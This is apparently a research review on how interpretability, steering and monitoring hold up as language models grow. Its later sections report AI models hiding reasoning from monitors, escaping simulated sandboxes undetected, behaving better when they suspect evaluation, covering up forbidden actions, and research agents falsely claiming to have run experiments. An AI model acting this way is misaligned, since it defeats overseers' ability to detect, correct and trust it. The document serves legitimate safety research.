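| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

Steering worked about as well at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion. The number of concepts above the threshold rose with model size, probably because the larger models know more. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens was far more accurate on questions the model answered correctly, so a model that knows more answers will tend to have more concepts above the threshold.

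Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues found the reverse in OLMo 2 in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They steered the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text, using four kinds of steering vector for each. They scored the text on how well it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was. The smaller model did better on average in 14 of the 16 combinations, significantly so in 8, while the larger model was significantly better in 2.

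Steering strength is a problem in this comparison too. The researchers pooled results from the same ten multipliers for both models, so a model that works best at other strengths would do worse. They also added a vector at every layer, and the 32-billion-parameter model has twice as many layers as the smaller one. They limit their conclusion to OLMo.

These studies also disagree because they measure different things. A vector that raises the probability of "Paris" does not necessarily produce 256 tokens of coherent, sycophantic text. The best layer for steering is about 40% of the way through Llama 2 for refusal, but about 80% of the way through Qwen3 for concepts such as Paris. The choice of concept can matter more than the choice of model. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts, a larger difference than between any two Qwen3 sizes in the table.

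*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the dataset used to build a steering vector often explains its success better than the model does. The paper finds that, across model families, steering is more reliable when activations with the behaviour are well separated from those without it. Two studies that use different datasets can therefore report opposite trends with model size even if size has no effect.

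Steering may also fall behind alternatives that improve more with model size, even if it doesn't get weaker itself. In AxBench, prompting did much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while steering with difference of means did not improve. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so engineers who can use either method may have less reason to steer as models improve.

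### Resistance to steering

A model might also recover after steering has changed its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 requests to explain ordinary subjects. They added an SAE direction for something unrelated at every token of the answer, and adjusted the strength for each direction until the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Matching the damage this way avoids much of the problem with raw multipliers.

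In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards the topic of body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100, though it mentioned Snell's law from optics, which was irrelevant.

With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all its answers. The second figure was below 1% for each of the other four models. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

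Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect that someone has changed its activations. The researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic openings of steered answers as if it had written them, and it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Steering makes these corrections rarer and less successful. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases under matching conditions, and about half of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 95% of the unsteered model's.

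The text that follows a restart is harder to explain, because the model mostly stays on topic while the steering continues. Recent on-topic text might be enough to keep it there. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length. Its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 with no opening and 54.5 after a real restart. Recent context accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest could come from some internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction.

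McKenzie and colleagues also looked for SAE entries involved in the correction. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero cut successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they did the same to random entries with similar activity, the rate was 4.2%. With nearly 4,900 answers in each condition, the drop is about 2.8 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance, but almost three quarters of the corrections remained.

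It isn't clear that size causes the resistance. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 also stayed below 1%, so the evidence for an effect of size comes from one model. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with roughly 60% in three of the other models, which left it more layers in which to recover. They chose that layer because it gave better results than the one where the SAE was trained.

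Instructions had a much larger effect than any internal edit. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had less effect on smaller models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't raise the share of restarts that helped.

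A rate of 3.8% is so far a minor nuisance for auditors, but it excludes recoveries without an explicit restart. The main experiments steered models towards irrelevant topics. The study did not test steering towards honesty or away from evaluation awareness, where a model may not treat the steered text as a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the tendency to recover from steering could protect a model from an attacker but also obstruct an engineer who is steering it for safety.

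### Noticing injected concepts

A model could also report the steering itself. In Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), an experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it notices one. In one trial, the injected vector was the difference between the model's activations for text in capitals and for a control text. Claude Opus 4.1 responded that it detected an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting.

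At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. They almost never claimed to detect anything when nothing had been injected. The models reported an injection before the concept had appeared in their text, so the evidence must have come from their activations. They could not have inferred it from their own output, for example by noticing that they kept mentioning the ocean.

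These two were the most capable models in the study and generally did best, but the results for other models didn't follow a simple trend and depended on post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports moderate detection rates with no false positives, and detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had learned to be in post-training.

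Open models show some of the same ability. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The paper examined the model's answers and also the probabilities of possible answers, which can reveal a signal too weak to change what the model writes. These probabilities carried at most 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time. Detection depended heavily on the prompt's wording in this model, but less in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B.

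In other replications, large open models often detected that something was unusual but named the wrong concept, typically a common, concrete one such as an apple. This may reflect a general ability to detect abnormal activations rather than an ability to identify a specific concept.

Training can make small models much better at detecting and naming injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to report brief injections, and it could then name concepts that were not in its training examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a later experiment by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and correctly named 71.2% of new concepts, without false positives. Detection therefore doesn't require frontier scale, and a low detection rate in a model without this training may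 understate what it could learn to do.

This could complicate audits that rely on steering. If a model detects that someone is suppressing its awareness of a test, it could infer from the intervention that it is being tested. The experiments above used a prompt that asked directly about injections, so they don't measure how often a model would notice one during an ordinary task.

### Circuits and the type of attention

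Researchers commonly expect larger models to spread each computation over more components, which would make circuits harder to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested this on three Pythia and three Qwen 2.5 models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

Pythia and Qwen 2.5 use different kinds of attention. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much information to copy from each token's value. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen 2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Many recent models do this to save memory.

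Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The tasks were naming the person who receives an object, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts that all models in the family knew.

| Model | Heads removed, names | Heads removed, repetition | Heads removed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | couldn't do the task | 135 |
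| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Results differ much more between the families than between sizes, especially for facts. Neither family shows a consistent trend with size. This agrees with results from the image classifiers Cammarata trained, which stayed readable over a 300-fold range of sizes.

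But the counts for the two families aren't in the same units. In Qwen 2.5 7B, each set of values serves seven query heads, so removing it disables a quarter of the attention in that layer. Removing six sets could affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B on the repetition task. The difference on facts is still large after this correction, since removing one set affects only seven query heads, while 93 heads were removed from the largest Pythia model.

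The factual result may have another explanation. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head is in the first layer for both names and facts. Disabling a large part of that layer could damage everything later layers do, so the head may be a general bottleneck rather than where the model stores its facts. Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a control and found no such damage, but a better control would remove a different first-layer head or measure the damage to unrelated text.

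The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the smallest Qwen model, which needs one removal for facts according to the results table but eight according to the text. The model families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models that differ only in attention type. The results are still evidence against the idea that circuits inevitably become more spread out as models grow, but they cover only three simple tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

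### Models trained to be readable

If architecture affects how easy a model is to explain, developers could choose an architecture that makes explanation easier. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

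The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

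Some circuits are small enough to describe completely. The quotation mark circuit, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides how many brackets close a list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it correctly predicted failures on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

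Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its text prediction and made its circuits smaller. But it was difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore rule out training frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation mark signal in a sparse model and mapping the change back made the ordinary model, which had only four layers, much more likely to output the other kind of mark.

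Steerling-8B, which Basu and colleagues used in their medical study, gives up much less capability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company Guide Labs built it. Between the transformer and the final matrix, they inserted a module that splits the activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a combination of about 33,000 named concepts, u is a combination of unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the final matrix is linear, every token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. An automated system labelled the training text with the named concepts, and training rewards the model for detecting them.

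Madsen and colleagues trained smaller versions of Steerling over a thousandfold range of compute and tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute. In Steerling itself, the named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each prediction. A language model rated how well named concepts' most promoted tokens matched their labels, and the average rating was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

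These trends are partly expected because training directly optimises two of the measures: how accurately the model detects concepts and how independent the named and unnamed parts are. Training also favours a small remainder, which raises the 88% figure, and that figure includes unnamed concepts. The match between tokens and labels is better evidence because training doesn't directly reward it. The two kinds of scaling also had different effects, as this match improved mainly with more training text, while detection and independence improved mainly with more parameters.

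None of the four measures shows that a person can control the model by changing its concepts. In the medical study, suppressing Steerling's hazard-related concepts worked no better than suppressing random ones.

Steerling's benchmark scores are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. No ordinary version of Steerling was trained on the same data, so that gap doesn't isolate how much readability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the reduction stays fixed as models grow. But the list of concepts was the same size throughout, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. That puts the smallest readable models at a disadvantage and makes the trend with size look better than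 it otherwise would. Steerling's loss was also slightly worse than predicted from the smaller models, at 2.72 rather than 2.61.

Steerling is far closer to practical use than the weight-sparse models but still a long way from the frontier. Its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many. The trends would apply to such models only if they continued well beyond the range that Madsen and colleagues tested.

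## Arguments about which limits will last

Outsiders can't compare frontier models of different sizes, and nobody can test future models, so forecasts depend partly on expert judgement. Experts know things that are never published, such as which projects their teams abandoned. But they work in a small field, read the same results and often have a stake in the answer. For example, Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Dan Hendrycks, a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, works on a rival approach. Experts mainly disagree about whether the current limits come from the tools or from the networks themselves.

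### The case that the tools are at fault

Cammarata recalls that in 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model on how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In his own audits, he now finds most neurons readable in much larger models, which he attributes partly to better tools.

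One of his examples shows how an auditing tool can make a neuron's functions seem unrelated. The tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic also had several other functions, but it had looked only at the preceding text. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

If networks were readable all along, researchers can study them directly. Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments on a scale people can't match. This approach could keep up with larger models, because better models also make better research agents.

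Tigges and colleagues say it would have counted against the idea if neurons rarely had an identifiable role, responded to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or had descriptions too vague to predict their activity. None of these was true of most neurons in the model they tested. The neurons also had most of their influence when their activity was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where the descriptions were most precise.

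Cammarata's essay drew enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Both were responding to the October essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis. The November study by Tigges and colleagues partly answers Potts, because it tested whether descriptions predict what neurons do. It does less to answer Hilton, because descriptions of single neurons don't explain how thousands of neurons together produce a decision. Hilton's percentage is hard to check because the field has no agreed measure of how much of a model people understand.

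### Whether automated readers can keep up

If only a frontier model is capable enough to automate the interpretation of another frontier model, people have to rely on an interpreter that may have the same faults. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, November 2026) argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If that is right, a weaker model has counterparts for much of what a stronger one represents, and people could use a weaker model they trust to interpret a stronger one.

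The post begins with Person Do Thing, a party game in which players describe a secret word using only 33 permitted words. Simple words such as "chocolate" and "salt" are easy to get across, but a word like "mortgage" would presumably take much longer. Similarly, a weaker model could translate the concepts it shares with a stronger model but struggle with those that only the stronger model has, and auditors need to know about both kinds.

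NLAs avoid this mismatch because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build them from copies of the model under study, so an NLA improves along with the model it reads. But if the model is untrustworthy, its copy may be too. Greater capability also hasn't prevented confabulation. The NLA for Opus 4.6 still got most specific details wrong.

Someone also has to check the automated researchers. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents MechEvalAgent, a framework that checks whether research follows its plan, whether rerunning the experiments gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Agents sometimes claimed to have run ablation studies, which disable parts of a model to see what changes, when the code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance interpretability until people also automate some of the evaluation, and that nobody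 yet has the tools to check the agents that would do the evaluating.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful, but its optimism depends on a similar condition. It considers automated progress in interpretability likely because a program can verify much of the work, and warns that naive automation may work only on safety problems with well-specified objectives. Several existing metrics are poor objectives. For example, an agent rewarded for high automated interpretability scores could achieve them even on a network with random weights. Predicting the effects of interventions would be a better task because it requires more than a plausible label.

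Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic forecast in an April 2025 essay, setting a goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (as quoted by Longterm Wiki). Anthropic had not reached it by early December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that monitors Anthropic runs in production are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached the goal, because someone would need to know how many problems there are, including those that no method has found.

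### The case for partial tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Neel Nanda, a team member and one of the field's founders, had already said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

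The team gives several technical reasons. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Agents are harder to explain than chatbots because they sample text, call tools and work over many turns. Developers can design networks to be readable, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

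Another reason is that the team could hardly tell whether its old research was making progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it didn't know how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful. It now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. Examples include finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to do so for only about two weeks before looking for a task that would test their findings.

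The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort the field had put into them. The researchers didn't need a full account of the model to find that the 0% was unreliable. But the DeepMind team acknowledges that side effects of the steering are hard to rule out.

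Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. He accepts that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but his other reasons have more to do with new demands on the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and they may no longer be able to learn this from its written reasoning.

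| Team | Scaled back | Now working on | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering, research on SAEs | Safety problems with measurable proxy tasks, using the simplest method that works | Within about 10 years, with special interest in the next 2 to 5 |
| Anthropic | Explaining whole models by splitting them into components | Monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, basic research on model cognition and generalisation | Immediately or within 6 to 18 months |

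These decisions are serious evidence against the old approach, because both teams had invested heavily in it, but they are weaker evidence that it can't succeed. A team that expects very powerful AI within five years has good reason to drop a twenty-year project, even one that would eventually work. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

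A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical steps, and that such steps can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

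*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically to requiring every interpretability project to beat methods that only read a model's output, which take fewer resources. The projects that survive would be the ones that beat those methods on a task, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding. The post considers NLAs a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a claim, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor.

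The history of SAEs answers part of this objection well. Researchers who weren't working on practical tasks still relied on a metric, reconstruction error, which was a poor guide to what SAEs could do. The DeepMind team also accepts tasks that test understanding itself, such as predicting what happens when someone edits a prompt or an activation. The worry about lost discoveries is harder to answer, because nobody can count the discoveries researchers would have made with a different approach.

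### The case that the limits are deep

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a short mechanical explanation of a large model may not exist. They compare AI models to other complex systems, in which many weak connections between parts produce behaviour that no part has alone. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over another.

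Hendrycks and Hiscott's most precise argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that does the same. A summary that short must leave things out, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation that correctly predicts 99.99% of a model's answers would still be wrong 100,000 times in a billion, possibly in the cases that matter for safety.

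They also point to the field's record. In one 2021 study, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to fit a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs a single task, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, and later called the DeepMind team's change of course entirely foreseeable. He deserves some credit for that, though the omission was not a forecast with a date and a measurable outcome.

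The best reply is that auditors seldom need to explain everything a model does. They might ask, for example, why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The likely reason is that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, which takes only one sentence to explain even though the model is enormous. This example also makes the article's claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" look too strong now.

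The compression argument is much stronger against a general assurance of safety. To show that a model will never help with an attack or deceive its operators, an auditor has to cover every input, including unusual ones, which a collection of short answers to separate questions can't do.

The comparison with weather and brains is less convincing, because researchers can record every activation in a network, copy the network, and rerun it with a single change, which nobody can do with a storm or a person. Goodfire's results are also some evidence against the idea that behaviour depends on very many weak connections, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations barely raised the model's loss.

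Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study a model's internals. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. To support this approach, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one component. Amodei had hoped for an "MRI for AI", and they reply that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

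Representation engineering has already had practical uses, including making models more honest and more resistant to attack. But it relies on the same kinds of directions as probes and steering vectors, which also fail on unusual inputs. If mechanistic explanations fail because of edge cases, then edge cases are a problem for it too.

### Concepts that people lack

A model might also be hard to explain because it uses concepts that people don't have. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise this as a possible reason for the poor performance of SAEs, and say it is an assumption that AI reasoning follows processes a person could grasp. The concern grows with capability, because human concepts are enough for imitating human writing, but a model that solves problems no person has solved may have found better ones. Automated labelling would hide this, because the labeller has to describe every feature in existing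 words. An NLA has the same problem, since it has to write its descriptions in ordinary English.

Auditors may still be able to understand models that use concepts humans lack. People often learn new concepts, and someone who has no word for a feature can still measure what activates it and what changes when it is removed. Models also learn from human text, so they probably have recognisable representations of the things auditors worry about most, such as lying or being tested. In Cammarata's image classifiers, larger networks had neurons for narrower categories of car, which are still easy to understand. This is only modestly reassuring, because classifying cars doesn't require concepts beyond human knowledge. Both sides of the argument are still mostly conjecture.

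### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Interpretability competes with the simpler method of reading what a model writes while it works. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, and forecast that oversight of AI would become harder unless someone intervened. Follow-up tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) showed that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. This is one of the few expert forecasts in the area that anyone has checked, although some of the same people at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both made and checked it.

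One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. No model tested earlier had solved problems estimated to take such a student longer than about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would miss the work on such problems.

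Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute's result doesn't show how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

Monitors that check only a model's actions are also missing more. In the least protected of the institute's simulated sandboxes, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

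According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning, so these trends affect a method they already rely on. Google DeepMind and OpenAI report similar declines for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

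Internal methods can gain value from this without getting any better. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 90% of harmful actions, and a probe catches 40% independently of the monitor. Together they catch

1 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 94%

so the probe adds only 4 percentage points. If the monitor's detection rate falls to 50%, they catch

1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

and the same probe now adds 20 points. The probe has become five times as useful, but the share of harmful actions that neither of them catches has risen from 6% to 30%, so oversight as a whole is much worse.

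Lindsey gives this shift as a reason to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But unwritten reasoning may be harder for internal methods to follow too, because more of the computation happens between one token and the next. Training can also make internal signals less informative, so a tool that works on today's models may fail even on later models of the same size.

### What each position predicts for larger models

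Few of these researchers have published forecasts for particular failures, but their arguments imply some.

The first failure is that explanations are incomplete. If the tools are at fault, agents should be able to describe about as large a share of the neurons in a larger model as in a smaller one, and the descriptions should also increasingly explain behaviour. The DeepMind team expects a substantial part to remain unexplained, but thinks researchers can do useful work anyway. If the compression argument is right, an explanation of fixed length should cover less of a model as the model grows. Researchers could test this by replacing whole layers with predictions from neuron descriptions in models of several sizes.

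If confabulation comes from poor training methods, it should decline, because researchers can change the reward and more capable verbalisers should make better use of the new one. Supporters of partial tools would expect some improvement but still want independent evidence for any important claim. If larger models rely on concepts that people lack, descriptions could become more fluent while missing more of what the models represent.

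The mathematical ambiguity of explanations doesn't depend on model size, so it will persist whichever position is right. Optimists can expect agents to run enough experiments to eliminate most rival explanations. The DeepMind team's point about compensating components suggests many of those experiments will remain hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably expect more rival explanations in larger models, and would study patterns of activity instead of choosing between circuits.

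The disagreement about steering is different. Hendrycks and Hiscott are pessimistic about mechanistic explanation but optimistic about control, so they should expect steering to remain useful in larger models. Goodfire's view implies that understanding neurons and their connections better will reduce steering's side effects. The DeepMind team's approach implies no general trend, only that researchers should test steering against simpler methods on each task. The comparisons across model sizes are too inconsistent to favour any of these predictions.

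Optimists would expect researchers who understand a model's mechanisms to be able to predict which probe directions will work on unfamiliar inputs. Pragmatists expect probes to keep working where people can label good examples, as with cyberattacks, and to remain unreliable for deception until people can label that too. If no simple rule covers the important cases, probes will keep missing some of them however large the model is.

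Nobody in this debate argues that evaluation awareness will fade as models improve. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If networks are as readable as Goodfire believes, auditors should eventually be able to tell whether that thought changed the model's behavior. Supporters of partial tools expect to keep suppressing evaluation awareness and measuring the result, checking each new model for side effects. If the limits are fundamental, the awareness may become too entangled with the rest of a model's reasoning to remove without side effects.
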